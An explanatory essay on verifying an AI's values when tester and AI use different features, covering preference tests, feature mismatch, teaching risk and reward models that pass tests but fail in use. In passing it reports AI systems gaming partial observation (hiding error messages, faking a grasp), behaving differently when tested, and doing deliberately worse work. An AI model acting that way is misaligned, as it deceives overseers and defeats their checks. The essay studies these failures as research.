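# Can an AI's values be verified when it and its tester use different concepts?

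## What is being checked when an AI's values are tested?

Value verification is the attempt to find out whether a trained AI has the values of the people who intend to rely on it. Usually a tester (a person or group) writes questions or sets up situations, decides what the right answers are, and compares them with the AI's. If enough of them match, the tester concludes that the values match too. But the tester has to write the questions using concepts the tester understands. The AI may use different concepts, and in that case it is far from clear what a matching answer is evidence of.

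Much research on AI and human values is about teaching, in which people give a system examples, corrections or ratings and hope that it learns what they want. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) treats checking as a separate problem. The aim is a kind of driver's test, a short list of questions that a person could put to any robot, whoever built it. Unlike a teacher, a tester supplies examples without the answers and sees how the machine responds. The difference matters because a teaching method can guarantee that a learner will eventually approach the teacher's values without giving anyone a way to check whether a particular learner has done so. Testing is easier in one respect, since the tester only needs to find out whether the values agree, not exactly what the machine's values are.

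### Scores and rankings

In everyday talk a value is something like honesty or fairness, but researchers who test for values tend to use the word for whatever an agent's choices aim at. They often model this as a reward function, a rule that gives every state of the world a score. A floor-sweeping robot, for example, might score a point for each gram of dust it collects. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) uses this standard example to show how such a rule can miss its designer's intention, because the robot scores highest by tipping the dust out and sweeping it up again. Brown and colleagues call a robot aligned with a person when its behaviour is the best available according to the person's own reward function. The robot's scores can still differ from the person's, since doubling every score, for instance, doesn't change which behaviour is best.

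Nobody can read such a function directly from a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, so researchers often infer a ranking from the model's choices. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven language models which outcome they preferred in pairs such as lives saved in one country or in another. They fitted a score to every outcome so that a wider gap between two scores meant the model was more likely to pick the higher-scoring outcome. The scores correctly predicted about 94 percent of the choices held back from the fitting.

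A coherent ranking of outcomes can look like a value system and predict a model's answers very well without being what the model works toward. Zhou and Ackerman told models that a winning essay or translation would earn funding for some outcome, and the work was no better when the model ranked that outcome high than when it ranked it low. A panel of language models, judging blind, favoured the work for the high-ranked outcome 51 percent of the time. The models had room to do better, since work they produced after simply being urged to try hard won 77 percent of its comparisons. A tester who fits such a ranking should be careful about calling it the model's values.

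*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the more basic objection that preferences leave out much of what human values mean, and that a single scale of utility cannot represent values that people cannot weigh against each other. This seems right, but treating values as numbers attached to states is still useful, because if values are hard to verify in that simple form, richer values will probably be no easier to verify.

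Much of the field does not say which notion of values it has in mind. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 alignment papers and found that 79 percent neither defined nor described "values", while 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for them. These figures are rough. The team found the papers by following citations from four well-known works, and at least three of those were about training models on human preferences, which must have raised the 82 percent. Two readers also agreed only about 75 percent of the time on whether a given paper defined values, which is only modestly better than chance. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, selected 172 papers in a different way and similarly found that definitions of "value alignment" were "diverse and often shallow" where papers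 gave one at all.

### What the scores depend on

A reward function needs something to score. Brown and colleagues write theirs as a weighted sum of features, a feature being a property of a situation expressed as a number. For a robot carrying a mug of coffee, an example from Bobu and colleagues, the features might be the efficiency of the movement (x₁), how upright the mug is (x₂) and its distance from the owner's belongings (x₃). The reward is then

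R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃,

where each weight w sets how much its feature counts. A tester usually hopes to catch a disagreement over the weights, and the formal test that Brown and colleagues devised assumes that person and robot share the features. Bobu and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect this in practice. The person scores the scene over one set of features and the robot over another, and if the robot has no number for the tilt of the mug, no choice of weights will reliably keep the coffee in it.

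A concept is a way of grouping things that an agent uses to classify them, draw inferences and make choices. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) cites an image classifier that had learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. Such a classifier labels wolves correctly as long as they are pictured in snow.

A model encodes each input as a representation, an internal state that is usually a long list of numbers, with no labels for the concepts in it. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) sets out one common hypothesis, that this list is the sum of many such lists, one for each concept present. Researchers once found a component in a language model that encoded the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model kept mentioning the bridge. That component has an English name, but there is no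 guarantee that every component does, because people specify how models learn and not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

An ontology is the set of things and properties an agent uses to model the world. The standard example comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). An agent that models the world with classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, and its programmers have defined temperature as the movement of atoms. If the agent is then given a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it is no longer obvious how the goal applies. De Blanc considered a single agent that replaces its own ontology, but a tester and an AI can face the same problem from the start if the tester's values are stated in one ontology and the AI's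 choices are computed in another.

### Two foragers

Two foragers sort a mixed basket of mushrooms. One sorts by species and keeps the chanterelles, which are good to eat. The other has never learned species and keeps anything with an orange cap. They agree about every mushroom because chanterelles are the only ones with orange caps in the wood they have just left, and they would still agree after filling ten more baskets there. The next wood has jack-o'-lantern mushrooms, which are poisonous but also orange, and an untrained person can mistake them for chanterelles.

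| Mushroom | Chanterelle | Orange cap | Sorting by species | Sorting by colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanterelle (first wood) | 1 | 1 | keep | keep |
| Greenish death cap (first wood) | 0 | 0 | throw out | throw out |
| Jack-o'-lantern (next wood) | 0 | 1 | throw out | keep |

In the first wood, species and colour have the same number for every mushroom. A reward function that puts all its weight on species therefore gives the same scores as one that puts all its weight on colour, and a tester cannot tell them apart by asking about the mushrooms in that basket.

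Foragers do get poisoned this way when they forage somewhere new. *Amanita Species Mushroom Poisonings* (Brandecker, Hayman and colleagues, 2026) reports 39 suspected poisonings in northern California between November 2025 and March 2026, four of them fatal. Many of the patients had earlier foraged similar-looking mushrooms in other countries, where their way of sorting had presumably worked. They wanted mushrooms that were safe to eat, just as a botanist would.

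### What one answer can hide

Suppose the forager who knows species now tests a stranger. She holds up a pale chanterelle, asks "Would you cook this chanterelle?", and the stranger says no.

The tester could hear "no" for three different reasons. The two may disagree only about words, because the stranger calls this mushroom a girolle, as the French do, and thinks "chanterelle" means something nasty. They may have different concepts, because the stranger sorts mushrooms by colour and this cap is too pale to count as orange. Or they may share the word and the concept but differ in their values, because the stranger knows the species and cannot stand the taste.

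People who build software from experts' knowledge have long had trouble with differences in the experts' wording and concepts. Shaw and Gaines's *Comparing Conceptual Structures* describes a procedure for telling these differences apart. The experts first agree on a set of examples. Each expert rates the examples on their own scales, then on a colleague's scales without seeing the colleague's ratings. If the ratings on a shared scale diverge, the experts are using one term for two concepts, and if the ratings on two scales with different names match, they are using two terms for one concept. According to Shaw and Gaines, no comparison is possible when the experts share neither examples nor scales. They also mention that a mathematician can derive the same theorem by algebra or by geometry, though the two routes share only the result.

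Without a procedure of this sort, people mostly fail to notice that their concepts differ. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked about 1,800 people questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Participants gave the same answer 88 percent of the time when asked again, but two people picked at random agreed only about half the time. From these answers, the team estimated that a common noun has at least ten to thirty variants of meaning in the population. Participants tended to expect two thirds of other people to answer as they did, almost regardless of how many did. A different hunch about finches may not amount to a different concept of a finch, and for most purposes the variation would not matter. In a second experiment, participants mostly agreed that seals are slippery but were divided over whether they are graceful.

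An answer shows a person's values only through that person's words and concepts. Suppose a forager puts a jack-o'-lantern, a poisonous orange mushroom, in her basket. If she wants a safe supper and sorts mushrooms by colour, she shares the tester's values but has a dangerous concept of which ones are edible. She may instead know the species and be collecting orange things for a shop window, in which case she shares the tester's concept but has a different aim. Watching her pick up the mushroom does not settle which is true, so the tester needs separate evidence of how she sorts. Rane and colleagues use an example with children. A young child believes that a tall thin glass holds more juice than a short wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. An adult who takes the child's protest for greed could be wrong, because the child may care about fair shares as much as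 anyone.

Matching answers are no more reliable as evidence about values. A dinner guest who wanted to kill everyone at the table, and wrongly believed chanterelles were poisonous, would add them to the pan, and so would a good host who knew they were edible.

The tester does not need to have the same concepts as the AI. No two people have identical concepts, yet people can sometimes judge each other's values. *Avoiding Conflict* argues that speakers can coordinate without conceptual agreement. The tester does need some assurance that, in the situations that matter, the difference in concepts will not change the choice. People already have much of this assurance about each other because, as Rane and colleagues note, humans have a lot in common in how they conceive of the world. With an AI, somebody has to provide it, and some researchers, including Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho (2023) in *Concept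 Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, conclude that work on shared concepts has to come first.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) defines a language model's values as the "latent and stable preference structure" behind its subjective judgments. The study measures them with two frameworks that social scientists built for people, the World Values Survey and Schwartz's theory of basic values, and places models and human respondents in the same ten-dimensional space. This makes the results easy for people to understand, but it also means that a model and a person could have the same position in that space while the model's answers depended on something that none of the ten dimensions describes.

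A tester has to ask questions in their own terms, but an AI's choices may depend on features for which the tester has no concept. Can the tester ever establish that the AI shares their values?

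## How does a value test work when tester and AI share the same features?

If a tester and an AI use the same features to evaluate the world, a short test can sometimes prove that their values agree. Brown and colleagues showed this for robots in small simulated worlds, one of which needs a test of only two questions. The proof relies on strong assumptions about the robot, and the hardest to defend is that it shares the tester's features.

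### Which robots count as aligned?

A robot's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state of its world. The value of a policy from some state s is the total reward it can expect to collect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. Brown and colleagues leave room for small shortfalls by calling a robot aligned to within ε if, from every state,

V_best(s) − V_robot(s) ≤ ε,

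where V_best is the value of the best possible policy, V_robot is the value of the robot's own, and both use the tester's reward function. Exact alignment means that ε is zero. The definition is demanding because it covers every state. A robot that does well from its usual starting point is not aligned if it would blunder after someone set it down in a far corner.

Watching the robot in every state would take too long, so the tester asks about its reward function and works out its behaviour from that. This requires the robot to be rational, which here means only that it takes actions that maximise its own reward. Rationality ties the robot's behaviour to its reward, including in situations the tester never asked about. It doesn't rule out any policy by itself, since any behaviour is optimal for a robot whose reward is always zero.

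The tester's weighted sum of features is w · φ(s) and the robot's is w′ · φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of feature values they share. Each possible robot is therefore a point w′ in a space with one dimension per feature, and the tester needs to know whether that point lies in the right region.

Brown and colleagues require that, for any weights in that region, every policy that is optimal for the robot is also optimal for the tester. Such a robot can break ties in any way and still do what the tester wants. Earlier research on inferring rewards from behaviour used all the weights under which the tester's favourite policy is optimal. That set is too broad for a test because it includes a robot that scores everything at zero, for which every policy is optimal, including driving into the sea.

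### How a question cuts the space

A preference query asks which of two courses of events the robot prefers, for instance path A or path B across a grid. If Φ(A) and Φ(B) are the feature totals along the two paths, the robot prefers A exactly when

w′ · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0.

The weights that make the left side zero form a flat boundary through the origin, which is a line for two features and a plane for three. Each side of the boundary is called a half-space, and the tester learns from the robot's answer which one contains the robot's weights. Each further question cuts the remaining region again, and the weights left after all the cuts form a wedge with its tip at the origin.

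One cut leaves half of all directions open. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) uses the same geometry to teach a learner and warns that, after a single well-chosen answer, the learner's average guess can point in exactly the right direction while the learner remains very unsure.

Brown and colleagues proved that one set of cuts is enough. These cuts come from comparing, in every state, each action that is optimal for the tester with each action that is not, assuming that the robot follows the tester's best policy afterwards. Suppose the robot's weights give the tester's optimal action the higher value in every comparison. Then no single departure from the tester's policy would raise the robot's expected reward, and by a standard theorem the policy is optimal for the robot too. Every departure to an action that is not optimal for the tester would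 lower the robot's expected reward, so none of the robot's optimal policies can contain such an action.

That could mean a great many comparisons, but most are redundant. If a robot gives green more weight than white, and white more than blue, it must give green more than blue, so the tester doesn't need to ask about that pair. Linear programming, a routine calculation, removes every comparison that the others imply. In the team's random grids, the number of remaining comparisons grew with the number of features.

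The condition is stricter than necessary. Suppose a tester allows a robot to cross a river by either of two bridges but not by swimming. A robot that ranks the left bridge first, swimming second and the right bridge last will always take the left bridge, so it behaves perfectly. It still fails the test because it ranks swimming above the right bridge, which the tester allows.

### Two questions on an island

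One of the team's worlds is an island on a grid, with a green goal cell, white land and blue water. The tester's weights are +50 for green, −1 for white and −50 for blue, so the best policy is to take the shortest route to the goal that avoids water. The team's method produced two preference queries. One checks that the robot prefers moving to the goal over visiting more white cells, and the other checks that it prefers visiting white cells over blue ones.

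Suppose the goal query compares one step onto green with three steps on white, and the water query compares three steps on white with one step on blue. (These path lengths are made up, and the sums ignore discounting.) A robot passes if w_green − 3w_white and 3w_white − w_blue are both positive.

| Weights for green, white, blue | Goal query | Water query | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, −1, −50 (the tester's own) | 53 | 47 | passes |
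| 5, −0.1, −5 | 5.3 | 4.7 | passes |
| −5, −1, −50 | −2 | 47 | fails |
| 50, −1, −2 | 53 | −1 | fails |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | fails |

The robot in the second row has the tester's weights divided by ten, which doesn't change its behaviour. The one with −5 for green prefers wandering to arriving, and the one with −2 for blue would wade to save a few steps. The robot with no preferences fails because the test requires a strict preference. On the team's actual grid, with paths chosen by the method, two queries are provably enough to test any rational robot that scores the world on these three features.

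### What the tester can ask for

A tester could also ask about things other than preferences. In the table, k is the number of features and d is the largest number of states a single action can lead to.

| The tester asks for | Questions needed | Exact verification? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's weights | 1 | yes |
| Its reward in particular states | at most k | yes |
| The value it expects from states and actions | at most k(d + 1) | yes |
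| Its preferences between paths | one per remaining cut | yes |
| The action it takes in a state | no finite number | no |

If the robot reports its rewards, each answer gives the tester a linear equation in the unknown weights, and k independent equations determine k weights. The tester can also use expected values, because subtracting the value of what comes next from a state's value gives that state's reward. Both methods require the robot to report its own numbers accurately, whereas a preference query only requires it to choose.

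A tester can't verify a robot's values with certainty from a finite number of actions, even though actions seem like the most natural evidence. A robot that acts at random might pick the right action every time the tester looks. A robot with a 1% chance of error on each choice would pass a test of 100 actions more than a third of the time. Even a rational robot can pass the test and still act badly later if two actions tie under its own reward, because it may choose the good one while the tester is watching and the bad one another time.

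Brown and colleagues still tried tests based on actions, because often no other kind of test is available. One method used questions about the states where a wrong action would be worst for the tester. It needed more questions as the grids grew, even when the reward function was no more complicated. Another method, borrowed from research on teaching by example, caught nearly all the misaligned robots but occasionally passed one.

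### The driving experiments

On the island, the tester can write down the weights. Most people can't do this for anything they care about, so Brown and colleagues also built a test from a person's choices. Each question showed two paths that a car might take around another car on a simulated road, and software estimated the person's weights from the answers. The team then removed redundant questions and questions where the two paths scored almost the same, since a nearly aligned driver could reasonably disagree with the person about which of those paths was better. The remaining questions became the test.

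When the preferences came from a simulated person whose reward function the test-builder could not see, the best tests classified every candidate driver correctly. Collecting more than 50 preferences helped very little, and one perfect test used only six questions out of 100. To check these classifications, the team counted a candidate as aligned if it agreed with the simulated person on all the usable questions from a pool of more than a thousand. So six questions were enough to match the results of a much longer questionnaire of the same kind, which is useful but doesn't show that the approved cars drive well.

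A pilot study using the researchers' own preferences reached 72 percent accuracy at its best setting, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The researchers decided whether a candidate was really aligned by judging whether a path it produced looked reasonable. They call this procedure "unjustified" because it does not show how the car would drive in situations it rarely reaches. The study is therefore weak evidence that the method works with human values.

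### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the robot is rational, that its reward function is linear, and that it and the tester share the same features. Without such assumptions, verification becomes very hard. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof by Agarwal that checking an alignment property over every possible input is NP-hard for simple neural networks, so nobody knows an efficient general method. For systems that can run any program, no method can work in every case.

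Language models meet part of the rationality assumption. *Utility Engineering* (2025) put pairwise choices to 23 of them and found that the largest gave circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, less than 1 percent of the time. But the proof also requires the robot's actions to come from the same reward function as its answers. Zhou and Ackerman found that models did no better work for outcomes they had ranked high, and that widening the gap between the outcomes made no difference. The same models did do worse work when success would fund a harmful cause, and that work won about 40 percent of comparisons with work done for no cause. So something like a value was affecting their work, and the fitted rankings had missed it. A model might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proved in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that good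 answers do not then distinguish aligned models from others.

The linear reward function is less of a worry. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) uses preference queries to narrow down a set of possible reward functions, which can be neural networks, and tolerates some mistaken answers. The method is for teaching a robot, not testing one, but it suggests that reward functions don't have to be weighted sums to be narrowed down this way.

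Brown and colleagues defend the assumption of shared features in three ways. One is that a feature can be arbitrarily complex, and could even be learned by a neural network. This is a good answer to the objection that weighted sums are too crude for human values. But it doesn't show that the tester and the robot have the same features, and a feature learned by a network is probably harder for a tester to share.

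They also note that some robots can detect when their features fail to explain what a person is telling them, and can ask for help with the missing feature. This solves the problem for a robot that is still learning from its tester. But the driver's test is for finished robots, which may have no way of asking. Even a robot that could ask would have no reason to if its own features happened to explain everything the person had said so far.

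The last defence is that approximate features may be enough. A tester can write and mark the questions using only their own features, even if these capture their values imperfectly. Brown and colleagues take the driving pilot as a hint that this works, since the people in it judged the paths by eye. But they generated all the candidate drivers by varying the weights on the test's own features. The pilot therefore gives some evidence about whether those features could approximate a person's values, but none about what happens when the robot uses different features. A tester can still run the test on such a robot, but the proof that passing means alignment no longer applies.

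### A test without features

Brown and colleagues' second theorem needs no known features. The tester gives every state a score, by any rule, and rescales the scores so that the best state gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The tester then builds two artificial worlds. In every state of these worlds except the best and worst, the robot can either stay where it is or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability α and otherwise to the worst.

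Suppose the tester scores a state at 0.7 and will accept an error of 0.05. In one test world, α is 0.65 for that state, so the robot should stay. In the other, α is 0.75, so the robot should gamble. A robot that does both must score the state between 0.65 and 0.75. If it chooses correctly in every state of both worlds, its reward function is within 0.05 of the tester's for every state.

This limits how much the tester can lose in any environment that has the same states and rewards, no matter how its actions work. For example, if each step into the future multiplies a reward by 0.9, no policy can collect more than 10, and the robot will fall short of the best policy by at most 1.

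This test takes two queries under the theorem, but the answer to each is a complete policy, with a choice for every state. In a world of a million states, the tester would have to inspect about two million choices. Even so, checking the robot's reward function against the tester's never takes more than two queries, while the number of these queries needed to learn the robot's reward function to a given precision grows with the number of states.

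The theorem requires the tester and the robot to describe the world with the same list of states, even though it doesn't require them to share features. If the tester's list has one entry for "orange mushroom", a robot that scores chanterelles and jack-o'-lanterns differently has no single score for that entry. The tester could avoid this by describing states in enough detail to preserve every distinction, perhaps by listing every pixel the robot sees. But then the tester would need a score for every possible image, and people's values aren't scores for images.

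### Tests of language models

Nobody seems to have extended the exact proof to language models, but some recent tests have a similar structure. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku which of two patients should receive a kidney. The prompt described each patient by age, drinking habits and number of dependents. People had already answered the same 14 questions, and in nine of them the patients differed in only one respect.

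Most models agreed with the majority of people that younger patients and lighter drinkers should come first, but they disagreed about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the patient with fewer dependents. GPT-4o chose the patient with more, as people did, and would have passed a test that varied only one feature at a time, but it departed from the human majority when age and drinking varied too. That can happen because a question that varies only the number of dependents shows whether the weight on that feature is positive or negative, while a trade-off depends on how large that weight is relative to the others.

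In that study, the researchers described the features to the model in words. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, instead took them from inside the model. They trained small language models to write less toxic text, then tried to infer the training goal from their outputs. For each prompt, they paired the trained model's output with the original model's and looked for feature weights that scored the trained model's output higher. The method produces a range of plausible weights, which narrows with more evidence. When the team used the recovered reward to train the original model afresh, toxicity fell about as much as it had under the real training signal. Helpfulness was harder to recover, and the resulting reward picked out the trained model's output about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

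The features in this method are fixed averages of the model's internal numbers, and the range of uncertainty covers only the weights given to them. If the features leave out something that drives the model's behaviour, the range can narrow around a wrong answer. In one comparison, feeding in the evidence over several rounds shrank the range enormously while accuracy stayed about the same, so a narrow range is weak evidence that the answer is right.

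*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes a test that needs no reward function for the AI. The tester draws up a large collection of requirements, each with its own situations, a measure of failure from 0 to 1, and a limit on acceptable failure. The tester then samples some requirements at random and approves the system only if it passes them all. With 120 sampled requirements and 35 examples of each, a system that exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 on over 5 percent of the whole collection has less than a 5 percent chance of approval.

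This guarantee holds for any system, rational or not, whatever features it uses, as long as its designers stopped changing it before the sampling began. This generality requires a weaker guarantee, since an approved system may still fail badly on a few requirements, or in rare situations within a requirement that it passes on average. The guarantee also covers only the collection from which the tester samples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose requirements that capture what people intend, and a tester who has no concept for a distinction cannot write a requirement about it.

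## What goes wrong in a preference test when the features differ?

A tester can give a preference test to an AI whose features differ from hers, and she will not see the difference from the procedure. How much she can learn about the AI's values from matching answers depends on how the features differ.

An AI that helps run a care home might care about something for which the tester has no concept, such as a pattern in the residents' movements that nobody has named. The tester cannot ask about that pattern, so it will vary in her scenarios only by accident.

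The AI might instead lack a feature that she cares about, such as loneliness. It may still seem to care whether people are lonely if it counts meals and lonely residents eat less.

The AI and the tester might also each have a feature they would call "well" that covers different cases. The AI might count a heavily sedated resident as "well" because he is calm, while the tester would not.

### Being well and saying so

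Suppose the tester counts the residents who are well, and the AI counts the residents who report being well. With the counts in that order, the tester's weights are (1, 0) and the AI's are (0, 1). In every test scenario the residents all report accurately, so the counts are equal and the tester and the AI give identical answers. Once the AI starts work, it has to choose between two plans. Under plan A, five residents will be well, but two of them will never say so. Under plan B, only two will be well, but six will say they are, to avoid the extra check-ups that complaining brings.

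| Option | Well | Report being well | Tester's score | AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test option 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Test option 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Plan A | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Plan B | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

The tester would choose A and the AI chooses B. More questions of the same kind would not have helped. The two test options differ by (2, 2), so an AI with weights (a, b) prefers the first if 2a + 2b is positive. Any other pair of options with true reports also tests only whether a + b is positive, so in the half-space picture a thousand such queries cut the space of weights in the same place as one. The weights that pass include (−1, 2). An AI with these weights would prefer fewer residents to be well if the number who say they are well stayed the same.

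Plans A and B differ by (3, −3). Only a query like this, where the two differences have opposite signs, makes the tester and the AI choose different options. (If one difference is zero, one of them is indifferent, which the tester will notice only if she lets the AI report a tie.)

The tester needs both concepts to write such a query on purpose. If she has never separated being well from saying so, she won't think to invent a resident who is ill and says he is fine. She might still include one by chance if her scenarios vary enough. If one in a hundred possible queries separates the two reward functions, a test of 100 random queries will miss the difference 37 percent of the time, and a test of 300 will miss it about 5 percent of the time.

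She also has to mark the lucky query correctly. If she knows who is really well, the AI's choice of plan B will look like a plain mistake, and she can fail the AI without understanding why it chose that plan. But if she finds out who is well by asking the residents, she will mark plan B as correct.

The AI would give the same answers if it had both features and gave no weight to being well. That would be an ordinary disagreement about values, and this test would miss it too.

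### A formula for the mismatch

Bobu and colleagues state the mismatch between a robot's features and a person's formally. If φ_R is the robot's list of feature values in some situation and φ_H is the person's, their measure of alignment is

ψ = − min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ · (number of robot features).

F is a linear map that predicts the person's features from the robot's. The formula sums the squared errors of the best such map over all situations and adds a penalty of λ for each feature the robot has. The errors are large if the robot lacks something the person uses. The penalty discourages features the person doesn't use, because a robot might learn to depend on them by mistake.

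In the care home, the AI's only feature is the number of reports. In the test scenarios, it predicts the number of well residents perfectly, so the error is zero. For plans A and B, the best map from reports to well residents multiplies the number of reports by 0.6. It predicts 1.8 and 3.6 well residents where the true numbers are 5 and 2, for a total squared error of 12.8. Bobu and colleagues sum the error over all situations, but a tester can sum it only over those she has thought of, and in her scenarios the AI's feature looks perfect.

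### Teaching risk

This measure doesn't show how much a missing feature could cost. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, proposed a number for that. They studied a learner that copies a teacher's behaviour but sees only part of what the teacher sees. A matrix A turns the full list of features φ(s) into the learner's view, Aφ(s). The true reward has weights w\*, scaled to length 1. A change v in the features is invisible to the learner if Av = 0, and the teaching risk is

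ρ = max ⟨w\*, v⟩, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

ρ is the most that a change of length 1 can alter the true reward when the learner can't see the change. It ranges from 0, when nothing hidden from the learner affects the reward, to 1, when everything that affects the reward is hidden.

Let μ be the list of feature totals that a policy can expect to collect, with later ones counting for less. If the learner copies the teacher perfectly as far as it can see, the difference in their true rewards is at most

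ρ · ‖μ(teacher) − μ(learner)‖.

If the copy is only accurate to within ε in the learner's view, the difference is less than ε/σ + ρD. Here D is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies, and σ is the smallest factor by which the learner's view can scale a visible change.

Haug and colleagues illustrate this with five cells in a row, worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Each cell is a feature, but the learner can see only whether it is in the middle one. The best policy is to go right and then alternate between the last two cells, which earns an average of 0.75 a step. A learner that watches this might instead go left and alternate between the first two, earning −0.75, because it can't tell the two policies apart. The teacher can reduce the possible loss by demonstrating a mediocre policy. If she alternates between the third and fourth cells, the worst policy that looks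 the same to the learner alternates between the second and third and earns −0.25.

In this world, the risk is the length of the part of w\* that belongs to the hidden cells:

| Cells the learner sees | Squared weights still hidden, out of 2.5 | Teaching risk |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 1.5 | 0.77 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

Seeing the middle cell doesn't lower the risk at all, since its weight is zero.

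The team built a teaching algorithm on this number. In each round, the teacher gives the learner whichever available feature lowers the risk most, and the learner trains again. In simulated grids with 100 features, this did much better than adding features at random, and nearly as well as a far slower method that simulated the learner's training for every candidate feature. The bound was pessimistic, since learners often performed well even when the risk was fairly high, especially when later rewards counted nearly as much as early ones. In that case, a learner could do well by finding a single good place, however far away.

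### When the tester has the limited view

The teacher in that work knows the true weights and exactly which features the learner lacks, so she can calculate the risk and reduce it. A tester who lacks features herself is much worse off. Here the matrix A describes the tester's view, and the weights in the formula are the AI's. The formula gives how strongly the AI's choices can depend on things she can't see, but she can't calculate this because she doesn't know the AI's weights or which features she lacks. The problem is also harder to fix, because someone has to teach her the missing feature, and perhaps only the AI has it.

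The tester loses nothing if a feature she can't see affects only the AI's choices between outcomes she values equally. She loses if the AI gives up something she values to get more of that feature. She can also lose if the hidden feature is something she values herself, such as the health of residents she knows only from their reports.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed people who judge an AI's work after observing only part of it. In their model, a person compares two pieces of work by the value they expect each to have, given what they can observe. The team proved that some differences in values never affect these comparisons, however many the person makes. These differences, which the team calls the ambiguity, average out to zero under the person's beliefs, whatever the person observes.

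In one example from Lang and colleagues, an AI installs software and can use a command that hides error messages. When an installation succeeds, the log looks the same with or without the command. The person's choices therefore determine only the average value of the two cases, and are consistent with values that make a success with the command enormously good. Lang and colleagues study what a learner can infer about a person, but their result also limits what a tester can put in an answer key. Two testers whose values differ only in ways their choices can't reveal will write the same key, and an AI that matches it may agree with either of them.

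The result is less worrying when there is no ambiguity. Lang and colleagues proved that, in that case, small errors about what the person believes lead to only small errors about what the person values.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a person's ontology as a list of features, since nobody has beliefs about every detail of what an AI did. They separate the features an outcome has from those the person believes it has. In an early experiment, people watching a video approved of a robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball but was only in front of it. If we know they believed the hand had grasped the ball, their approval is still good evidence that they value grasping.

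This approach removes the ambiguity if the person's beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. The care-home scenarios fail this condition because the two counts never vary independently. The approach also needs a list of the person's features, and Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has one.

### Learned rewards that pass and then fail

Simulated robots have failed in this way. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) wrote a true reward function for each of three tasks and used it to generate 52,326 comparisons between robot movements. They trained a neural network to predict the comparisons, checked it on new ones, and then trained a robot to maximise the network's score.

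| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly every spoon in the training data came from in front of the patient, so getting closer to the mouth was almost the same as moving further in that direction. The network learned to reward movement in that direction, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun because speed was slightly correlated with reward in the data. In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the robot's behaviour higher than that of a robot trained on the true reward, so the robots were following the learned reward.

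Higher accuracy didn't reliably lead to better behaviour. When the team added noise to the preferences, some networks with 99.5 percent accuracy produced worse behaviour than networks that had seen less data and had 98.5 percent accuracy.

Tien and colleagues also removed a feature. When the network could not observe the food on the spoon, the robot's success at feeding fell from 97 percent to 4 percent, because it spilled the food on the way to the mouth. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without observing the food, so the feature wasn't necessary for feeding, but the network needed it to learn the right reward.

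A preference test can work better when its comparisons are chosen to be informative. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) describes a simulated agent with a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves. The water is still once the agent reaches its goal and stops, so a reward model can learn to reward still water instead of reaching the goal. The paper's method selects the comparisons predicted to be most informative and sorts all the examples into one ranking. In a task with lava to avoid, this raised the average score from 8.7 to 17.7. The gains on other tasks were mostly smaller, and with five runs per task the statistical evidence is weak. The method also chooses from existing examples, so it can't help if none of them shows still water away from the goal.

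### Wrong features in current reward models

Chatbot developers also train reward models on people's comparisons, then use the models' scores to train the chatbot. These reward models still depend on the wrong features. *R-Align* (2026) examined two that write out their reasons and counted how often they chose the right answer for unsound reasons. On one benchmark, the rates were 59 percent and 40 percent, with a third model judging the reasons. These figures are only a rough guide, because a written reason may not be the real cause of a choice.

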